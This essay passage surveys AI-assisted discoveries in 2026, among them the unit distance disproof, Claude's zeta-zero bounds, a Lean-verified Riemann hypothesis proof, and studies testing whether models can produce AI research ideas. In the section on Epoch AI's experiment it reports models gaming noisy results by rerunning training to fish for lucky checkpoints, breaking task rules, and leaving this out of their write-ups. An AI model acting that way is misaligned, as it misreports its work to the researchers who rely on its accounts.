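Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that OpenAI's model solves the problem about half the time when given its largest budget, so a single lucky guess is unlikely to explain how it found an idea that had escaped people for 80 years. The mathematician Xiao Ma also found that GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, could disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. This supports Gowers's guess that the list of hints is short, and suggests that the hardest part was deciding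 where to look.

The model's choice of direction is also evidence against the idea that language models only repeat the most common opinion. Nearly everything written about the conjecture treated it as probably true, yet the model spent most of its time trying to disprove it. Shankar couldn't tell whether this came from good intuition, a willingness to try long shots or a general habit of attempting constructions. A model with only that habit would waste a lot of effort on true conjectures.

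### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function takes a number with two coordinates and returns another. The inputs that give an output of zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

Without a proof of the hypothesis, mathematicians tried to show that at least a fixed share of the zeros lie on the line. Levinson reached one-third in 1974, and Conrey passed two-fifths in 1989. By 2020, further refinements of Levinson's method had raised the figure to 5/12, just over 41.6 per cent. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) recounts this history and raises the figure to 67.2 per cent by a different method.

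That route began with work by Hugh Montgomery in 1973. He assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true and asked how many zeros are simple, meaning that they don't repeat. If *m* is the number of times a zero repeats, he showed that, in the long run,

sum of *m*² over the different zeros ≤ 4/3 × total number of zeros

where the total counts every repetition. We can think of the right-hand side as a budget. For 100 zeros, the budget is about 133. A simple zero uses 1. A double zero uses 4 but counts as two zeros, so it uses 2 for each, and zeros that repeat more often use even more. If 34 of the 100 zeros weren't simple, they would use at least 68 and the other 66 would use 66, for a total of 134. That is over budget, so at least two-thirds of the zeros must be simple.

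Montgomery assumed that all the zeros are on the line, so his argument couldn't show where they are. More recently Aryan, followed by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, showed that his calculation of the budget holds without this assumption. The remaining difficulty was that zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs whose contributions can be negative, so nobody could say how much of the budget such a pair uses. Goldston and Suriajaya had identified this obstacle and asked what would follow if somebody could remove it.

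Claude removed it by studying all the contributions together instead of one at a time. It arranged them in a matrix, a square table of numbers that stretches space by positive amounts in some directions and negative amounts in others. Each zero on the line adds at most one positive direction, while each pair of zeros off the line adds at most one positive and one negative. Enrico Bombieri had observed in 2000 that one can use the negative directions to count pairs off the line.

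Claude used the positive directions instead. It proved an inequality that links the number of these directions to the size of the whole matrix, which Montgomery's calculation gives. In effect, the inequality shows that zeros off the line each use at least 2 of the budget, as repeated zeros do. At most a third of the zeros can therefore be repeated or off the line, so at least two-thirds must be simple and on it. A better test function, which Montgomery and Taylor had already found, raises this lower bound to 67.2 per cent.

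The ingredients were all in print or close to standard. The addition was to combine Bombieri's way of counting directions, reversed to use the positive ones, with Montgomery's budget. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Alpöge and Furman (2026) say they know of no earlier work that did this.

### 650 failures and some encouragement

According to Anthropic, the work began when Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner asked it to try again. This time Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

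The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the pieces of text that models write. That is roughly 23 million words, at about three-quarters of a word per token. A person writing 1,000 words a day would need more than 60 years to write that much.

The first 650 attempts were fairly quick, while the second session explored fewer lines of work in much more depth, so it would be misleading to call the successful idea attempt number 651. Anthropic published a transcript of one of these lines of work, *How the one-half result was found* (2026). The copy of Claude in charge had told another copy to use the negative directions to limit the number of zeros off the line. The second copy found that this didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way that wasn't in its instructions. A further run then produced the inequality and the two-thirds result.

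This looks a lot like the process Weisberg described in human discoveries, in which people notice what fails and adjust. But the transcript leaves out the model's private reasoning, so it is better evidence of what the copy did than of why it changed course.

To check the result, copies of Claude searched for counterexamples, proved the theorem again from scratch and looked through 54 papers to see whether someone had already found it. Claude and another member of staff also wrote a version of the proof in Lean. Two experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice.

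Sumner's encouragement contained no mathematics, but Anthropic thinks it helped Claude overcome its doubts about making progress. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have picked up these doubts from text about how hard open problems are and how limited AI is. A model can apparently learn from human text which problems people consider hopeless, as well as how to solve problems. Most serious mathematicians avoided the Riemann hypothesis because of similar doubts, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

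The same article quotes James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, who thought the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". His judgement carries weight because he knows the field well and was careful about the result's limits. He saw no way for these methods to settle the Riemann hypothesis itself. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was struck that Claude had done research rather than just solved a specific problem it was given. Sumner had asked Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude itself found a related question that it could answer.

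Other mathematicians soon found different proofs. Lamzouri's *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) appeared in September and includes two further estimates. Ye's *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026) followed in November and derives the result using methods from Bombieri's paper and one by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined those papers to prove it 26 years before Claude did. Perhaps somebody could have, but Ye had what in Gowers's terms is a very generous set of hints, already knowing that the answer existed and roughly which tools would reach it.

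### Combination, exploration or a change of rules

Both discoveries fit Boden's description of combinational creativity. One used number theory to answer a question about points in the plane, and the other joined two lines of work on the zeta function. Boden thought the hard part for a computer would be recognizing which combinations were valuable. In these two cases, the models picked valuable ones, although mathematics gave them unusually good ways to test their choices.

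The unit distance disproof is also exploratory. Erdős's grid already used a number system, and Tao's comparison shows how to get from Erdős's construction to OpenAI's by gradually changing the degree and the number of primes. *Understanding AI* similarly argues that the model applied existing ideas cleverly without introducing a new technique.

The discovery is arguably transformational as well. Shankar describes two changes of outlook. The model kept the primes fixed while varying the number system, and it let the degree grow. Like Kekulé when he closed the carbon chain, the model dropped an assumption that others had made without much thought. But chemists in general shared Kekulé's assumption, whereas the model dropped an assumption common in one field by borrowing from number theory, where researchers were already used to varying the number system.

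Claude also dropped the assumption that Montgomery's budget could be used only if every zero's contribution was positive. Specialists may see this as the deeper change, since it removed an obstacle that experts had identified but failed to get past. But the room for improvement it opened looks fairly small. Claude's paper shows that no argument using only the same information can get beyond about 68.2 per cent. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) lists several slight improvements by other people, two of them dated the day after Claude's paper. The highest reaches only 67.35 per cent.

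Within weeks, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) reused the unit distance idea in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, where number systems of increasing degree disprove another famous conjecture. It concerns how many different results you get when you add or multiply every pair of numbers in a set, including each number with itself. The set 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives 9 different sums and 14 different products, while 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 gives 15 sums and 9 products. The conjecture was that for a large set, at least one of the two counts is always nearly as large as possible. Bloom and colleagues built sets of real numbers for which both counts fall well short.

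People did most of that work, according to the announcement discussed on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The blog post describes their proof the way others had described the AI's, as a hard-to-find combination of existing ideas. That description shouldn't count against OpenAI's model if it doesn't count against Bloom and his colleagues.

Other mathematicians are already building on the unit distance disproof, which is a promising start for a great insight. But neither discovery meets Wolf's standard of asking a question nobody had thought of. Erdős posed the question behind the first, and Goldston and Suriajaya had nearly posed the one behind the second.

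### How the methods compare with people's

The finished proofs look human. Shankar called the unit distance argument a "very 'human' proof", and a number theorist could have taken every step of it. Some of the models' working methods were familiar too. They generalised a known example, borrowed methods from other fields, abandoned failed attempts and reused what was left of them.

The way problems were chosen and the number of attempts were less familiar. Litt notes that a mathematician usually picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best independent AI mathematics has come from working through long lists of problems and solving some of them. A model's successes are therefore hard to judge without knowing how often it failed. OpenAI's success rate of about half applies to a single problem, which the company highlighted because the model had solved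 it. Wood adds that outsiders don't see all the times an AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof.

Dunbar found that biologists took most of their analogies from closely related work, but OpenAI's model took its main tools from a field that few people studying the problem knew well. This may be the clearest advantage of training on so much text, and it is close to what Patel had expected. The difference is in knowledge, though, and not necessarily in reasoning, since Wood's group of experts would have had the same knowledge between them.

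People also improved on the models' work. OpenAI's model built its towers in a way that was slightly harder to handle than the usual one, and nobody has been able to establish why. It also chose its primes with more subtlety than the argument needed. After reading the proof, Sawin realised that a single prime would be enough. The version in the *Remarks* uses the prime 101 and takes only a few pages. Wang thought the short length had made checking easier, and that mathematicians might have been less willing to go through the details of a longer proof.

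## Proofs that people cannot yet explain

Claude's August result on the zeta function had a short proof, which other mathematicians reworked within weeks. Between September and November 2026, AI systems helped settle much larger problems, with proofs that are far harder to read. The last of these proofs, of the Riemann hypothesis, was released as millions of lines of computer code with no written argument.

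### Fluids and waves

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* measures how thick the fluid is, and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could prove whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is blowup, in which the smooth motion breaks down after a finite time. The official rules let a solver prove blowup using a smooth outside force they choose.

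OpenAI took that route and released its proof in September. The announcement set off a heated dispute about how much people and AI had each contributed, as the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The theorem does not settle whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it.

The dispute involved Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent a year on a private project using models from both companies. They were extending a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed blowups under rough forces. In August, Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made this possible.

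According to Buckmaster, OpenAI staff told him in early September that an internal model had solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem after receiving only the problem statement. He also learned in those conversations that a whole team had worked on it, first giving the model easier problems, including Euler, and that the team had sent its first prompt after news of his own work reached the company. He asked whether the model had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into OpenAI's software. The staff said the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer his question about training. Buckmaster has stressed that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

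The theorem's value as evidence about AI insight depends on whether OpenAI's model or people chose to look for a forced blowup. In the unit distance problem, the hardest part seems to have been deciding where to look. If the model chose by itself to look for a forced blowup, it made a similar decision. If people pointed it there, its contribution was very large but mainly technical. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else on that route and doubted that a model given only the problem statement would arrive at it in a few days.

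In October OpenAI released hundreds more solutions to open problems. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. Ripples on a pond can pile up at a single point, but only for a moment, so a wave looks smoother over time than at its sharpest instant. The conjecture specifies how much smoother. It also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. People had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI reported that its models found the proof on 18 October and had put it into Lean by the next day.

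### What Lean establishes

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, he released a four-page note, which does not contain the proof, and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

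The hypothesis limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected pattern. If it is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to *x* is wrong by at most

√*x* log *x*/(8π)

for every *x* above 2,657. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The hypothesis guarantees that the estimate misses this by no more than about 1.1 million, and the actual miss is about 38,000. Without a proof, nobody could rule out much larger errors further along.

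A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof obeys fixed rules, so a person can trust the proof without following it. The kernel would reject the proof if there were a gap anywhere in the 17 million lines. People still have to check that the kernel works and that the final theorem states what it should.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The formal statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part one half, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly. Several proof-checking kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then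 accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

The check is also easy to repeat. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that one of the independent kernels accepted the entire proof in under 28 minutes. He also confirmed that the theorems depend on only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

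One remaining worry was that a definition deep in the archive might be empty, meaning that everything satisfies it. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examined this with another independent build. An empty definition in the middle of a proof may make some of the work pointless, but it can't make the conclusion false, because the conclusion uses only Mathlib's definitions and each step towards it still has to be valid.

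### How the argument works

Mathematicians can already describe the outline of the argument, and much of it is familiar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it.

The estimate concerns a weighted sum over the primes up to *x*, minus its expected value. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave whose height grows like *x* to the power of the zero's real part. A zero on the critical line adds a wave of height about *x*^0.5. A zero with real part 0.6 would add one of height about *x*^0.6, which is 100 times as high when *x* is 10²⁰.

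The hard part of the proof puts a ceiling on a positive combination of such sums:

combined sum ≤ *x*^(1/2 + 9*ε*)

where *ε* can be as small as one likes. The ceiling holds throughout certain long stretches, each running from some number *Y* to *Y*^1.5, and there are such stretches as far out as one cares to go. A wave from any zero to the right of the line would eventually break through it. The proof doesn't need a floor as well, since a wave that goes down also comes up. Finally, because zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, there are none to the left either.

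The mystery is why the ceiling holds, and Alpöge has given a partial answer. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had found a new proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. There the task becomes limiting how many solutions an equation has. His trick was to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repetitions. If there are *N* solutions and the zero at each one repeats *m* times, then

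*N* ≤ *D*/*m*

With a degree of 1,000 and ten repetitions, there can be at most 100 solutions. For a given degree, more repetitions lower this maximum.

Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear how to use the trick on the original hypothesis. The new proof imitates repetition using theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain acts as one more repetition. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

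That is recognisably an idea, and it can be stated in one sentence. But knowing that a chain of √*X* lifts works is far from understanding why. The argument for the ceiling also relies on results about Galois representations and Galois cohomology, two specialised parts of number theory, and few people know all the relevant areas well.

### Alpöge's share and Claude's

Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student, trying to learn every tool that might help solve it. The successful work took about six weeks. In Mowshowitz's summary, his timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI result in the style of Stepanov and ends on 16 November.

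He credits himself with the direction. He had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He counts tens of moments like the suggestion about √*X*. He has also admitted that he knows little about some of the mathematics involved. In the parts where Claude was the expert, he was passing on summaries he couldn't fully vouch for.

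Alpöge gave this account much sooner after the event than Poincaré gave his of the bus ride. But Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he is least able to judge the parts that Claude did alone. By his account, the person supplied the analogy and Claude supplied much of what made it work, including steps that astonished an expert. Claude had more mathematical guidance than in August, when its human partner mostly offered encouragement, but the problem was also far harder.

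Few people expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz notes that the forecast on the site Metaculus was for the 2040s as recently as July, and for about 2035 just before the announcement. Claude itself, when asked for the chance that such an effort would succeed within 40 days, estimated 0.05 per cent.

### The search for a readable version

Alpöge initially said that a written version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and that posting anything so unreadable would be inappropriate. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he admitted three days later that this figure was a joke and the real one was about 60,000. He also guessed that most of the argument would turn out to be unnecessary.

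According to Jay (2026), in the Chinese technology report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the final argument needs 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest consists of tools for that argument, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Only one of the 175,000 files contained any comments.

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting whatever the final theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and the result never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems.

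Written accounts have followed quickly. Rubinstein had already produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis from thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't prove those statements, and he calls it a work in progress. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) presents a full proof, following Sernau's arrangement for more than 550 pages. It relies only on the existing literature and never refers to the Lean code.

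A 940-page manuscript by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo also attracted attention in November. It is a separate attempt at the hypothesis and doesn't explain the proof by Alpöge and Claude. Masullo himself says it has a number of problems and is far from ready.

If Liu's account holds up, people no longer need Lean to believe the theorem. But by 5 December it had been public for at most ten days, which is very little time to referee more than 550 pages. Even a specialist who confirmed every page might still be unable to explain why the ceiling has to be where it is. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) comes closer to an explanation with a short derivation, but it leaves one arithmetic bound unproved, and the arithmetic is the difficult part.

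### Whether an unexplained proof counts as insight

De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to understand a proof and share it. For most of history, someone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Readers could then check those ideas themselves instead of taking anyone's word for the result. On this view, mathematicians could learn from a computer's certificate that the hypothesis is true, but they wouldn't get the understanding they wanted from a proof.

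This isn't a very strong argument about certainty. De Toffoli and Duede grant that ordinary proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often rely on results outside their expertise. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the Lean checks, while hardly anyone can personally check 550 pages of advanced number theory.

Their argument is stronger about what mathematicians can do next. Once people understood the unit distance construction, Bloom and his colleagues used the idea to disprove a second famous conjecture within weeks. A bare certificate doesn't allow that, though it does have some immediate uses. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis, and all of these now hold. Those results only required the hypothesis to be true, but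 mathematicians would need to understand the idea behind the proof to develop a new method from it.

A declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, describes solving problems as a proxy for understanding. The proxy is useful only while solving a problem goes together with understanding it. When people did all the proving, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been excellent evidence that somebody understood the primes much better than before. Alpöge published this one while admitting that he had yet to master much of the mathematics around it. That is a serious shortcoming in what the proof has given mathematicians so far, but it doesn't settle whether Claude had an insight, because a good idea can come from a source that explains it badly.

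Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, which came with no explanation but which people admired because it was unexpected and it worked. Yates thinks we will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment when we realised that AI had overtaken people in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking they do. The comparison is weak in one respect, because move 37 was a single move that any Go player could start studying that evening, while the certified proof that mathematicians received in November has 17 million steps.

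Alpöge regards publication as one step in a longer effort to understand and teach the argument, and he expected the argument to become much simpler, perhaps immediately. If he is right, the proof contained the idea before anyone could extract it.

Not every long proof contains such an idea. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. Two decades later, other mathematicians cut the number to 633, but they still needed a computer, and nobody had found a short reason why every case works.

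The Riemann proof already seems easier to explain. Its strategy fits in a few sentences, and Liu and Holtz have rebuilt much of it in ordinary mathematical language. The drop from 17 million lines to 76,000 is weaker evidence of a simple idea, since Alpöge had let the original grow excessively long. AI systems also did some of the explaining. Mathematicians are certainly interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

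### Quality, method and frequency

If "reproduce" means producing results as good as the best human ones, the Riemann proof qualifies. Anyone who had found it alone would rank among the great mathematicians. The quality of the ideas is harder to judge. Wolf would value a new link between areas of mathematics more than an elegant proof. Using chains of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's repeated zeros might become such a link if other people can use it on other problems. Either way, Alpöge shares the credit for it.

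We can learn very little from the proofs about whether Claude thinks as people do. Working out a simple case and looking for its counterpart in a hard one is an old human method, but Alpöge did that part. His recollections cover what Claude suggested, but not how it got there. It might have arrived at √*X* by analogy, by calculation, or by trying many lengths and discarding those that failed.

Hundreds of solutions in a month is far more than any mathematician produces, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems OpenAI's models tried. AI companies might publicise whichever problems happen to suit their models, but this is less of a concern with the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, more often than any other problem. However, it is only one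 success, and the model worked with an expert who had spent years preparing.

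## New ideas in science and AI research

In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture, Tao (2026) gave three reasons why mathematics suits AI unusually well. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, even if they disagree about which theorems are interesting, and computers can check proofs. Proofs need no laboratory or measurements, so a computer can do all the work. AI can also learn from a huge, high-quality literature. Tao thinks AI companies prioritize mathematics for these reasons. He calls AI's abilities "jagged" because models do far worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or lack data. Even in mathematics, he adds, most problems at the frontier remain unsolved after enormous amounts of computing.

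Most sciences lack at least one of Tao's conditions. A drug trial takes years, and researchers disagree on how to test a theory of consciousness. Early checks can also favour the wrong theory. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao*, an interview about Kepler, gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of circular orbits around the sun at first made worse predictions than the theory it eventually replaced. A machine rewarded for accurate predictions in 1543 might have learned to reject his insight that the planets orbit the sun.

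Ideas in AI research are generally easier to test than new drugs but harder to verify than mathematical proofs. The experiments run on computers and produce numerical results, but someone still has to judge whether those results are meaningful. Several groups have tested whether models can produce good ideas for AI research.

### Ideas on paper and in practice

The first large study is now dated because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one research idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five. Each idea had to be a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or factual errors. The team matched every human idea with one by the model on the same topic, and used a language model to rewrite them all in the same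 style. Then 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from.

The model had first written 4,000 short ideas on each topic. A program then removed near-duplicates, leaving only about 200 per topic, or 5 per cent. The model ranked these by comparing them in pairs. When Si and colleagues tested this ranking method on conference submissions, the model picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

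Reviewers judged the model's ideas significantly more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible. That was an impressive result for a 2024 model, but an idea can seem novel either because nobody has thought of it or because the people who did saw that it wouldn't work.

The same researchers therefore recruited 43 experts to carry out the ideas (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). They gave each expert one idea at random, 19 from people and 24 from the model. The experts spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

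| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

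The first reviewers had often assumed that a proposed method would work, while the second group could see that one method barely beat a simple alternative and another used far too much computing. Six of the AI ideas had also included expensive studies with native speakers or other experts, which the people carrying them out replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

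The human reviewers' scores before the experiments were mostly a poor guide to the scores afterwards. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting on paper tended to be among the less exciting once someone had tried them.

If a model and its reviewers are impressed by the same things, choosing from a large pool could explain part of the drop. Suppose the true quality of ideas has a standard deviation of 1, and judging them on paper adds a random error of the same size. The best-looking of 200 ideas will typically appear about 3.9 points better than average, but its true quality will be only about half that far above average. A person who chooses from five ideas will typically overestimate the winner by less. As the pool grows, the winner's apparent quality therefore rises faster than its true quality, unless the judging also improves.

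### Reinventing a training method

A newer experiment let models test their own ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

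Neither method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it slowed training, and after Epoch corrected for this and left out the parts that broke the rules of the task, 15 per cent remained. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, knowing that a useless method would sometimes score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but hardly mentioned them in its final write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Repeated attempts wouldn't help in this way in Lean, which gives the same result every time it checks a proof. Noisy experiments are a weaker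 check because an agent can exploit the noise by making many attempts.

By the time Epoch finished the report, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without citing a source for it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it didn't match the original. Since these models fell short even when they had access to the idea, a lack of insight can't fully explain Sol's and Fable 5's failures.

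SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is one of the ideas that worked. Most human researchers given the same assignment would presumably have failed too. The test shows that two models couldn't match a particular human success, but it doesn't show that they have worse ideas than a typical researcher.

### Two unpublished questions

Epoch told its models what to improve and how to measure it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a much more open-ended task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for working with tables was trained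 on. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which wasn't their weakest area.

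Both sets of authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them when the results were disappointing, usually starting with the most ambitious one. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

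The biologists Dunbar studied did roughly the opposite, suspecting their methods before their theories. This habit can lead scientists to keep a bad theory too long, but it can also stop them from abandoning a good one because of a badly designed experiment. A new idea often looks wrong at first because nobody has yet worked out how to test it properly.

The agents got criticism from an AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the points the human authors later made, such as that the data was hand-picked. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents also stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

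Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw many of the same problems. This time the agent spent all its money in just over two days, most of it on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they list this as a possible source of bias. They also mention that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. They didn't test that model, but Epoch did, and Epoch's result may understate what Fable 5 could do without those limits.

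The results may also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models' skills relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Proteins and a laboratory check

Biology is less like mathematics than AI research is, because a computer can't settle whether a molecule works, but some biological ideas are fairly quick to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that use reasoning and code to design proteins, which usually requires specialised AI.

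In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins, while specialised models supplied the chemical sequences for those shapes and selected which designs to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 designs tested, or 10.9 per cent, attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program, had reported 19 per cent, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

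The second test started from proteins that already worked. The models redesigned six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, by changing the parts that attach to the target. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70 per cent) still attached. For redesigned pieces of five antibodies used as treatments, 66 per cent did. These rates are much higher, but redesigning a working protein is easier than designing one from nothing.

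A success rate of 10.9 per cent is good enough when a laboratory can find the successes. If every design has that chance of attaching, 20 designs give about a 90 per cent chance that at least one will. Each research idea in the 2025 study took 103 hours to test, so testing 322 of them would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of one person's full-time work. A model whose ideas were equally good in both fields would therefore look far more successful in protein design.

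The protein results are better evidence that a general-purpose model can produce useful candidates outside mathematics than that it can find a new way of looking at biology. People chose the targets, and designing something that attaches to a given protein is a standard problem.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that comes much closer to great insight. It would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and check whether the model comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Epoch experiment is a small, modern version of this test, in which the model has to discover a training method instead of a theory of gravity.

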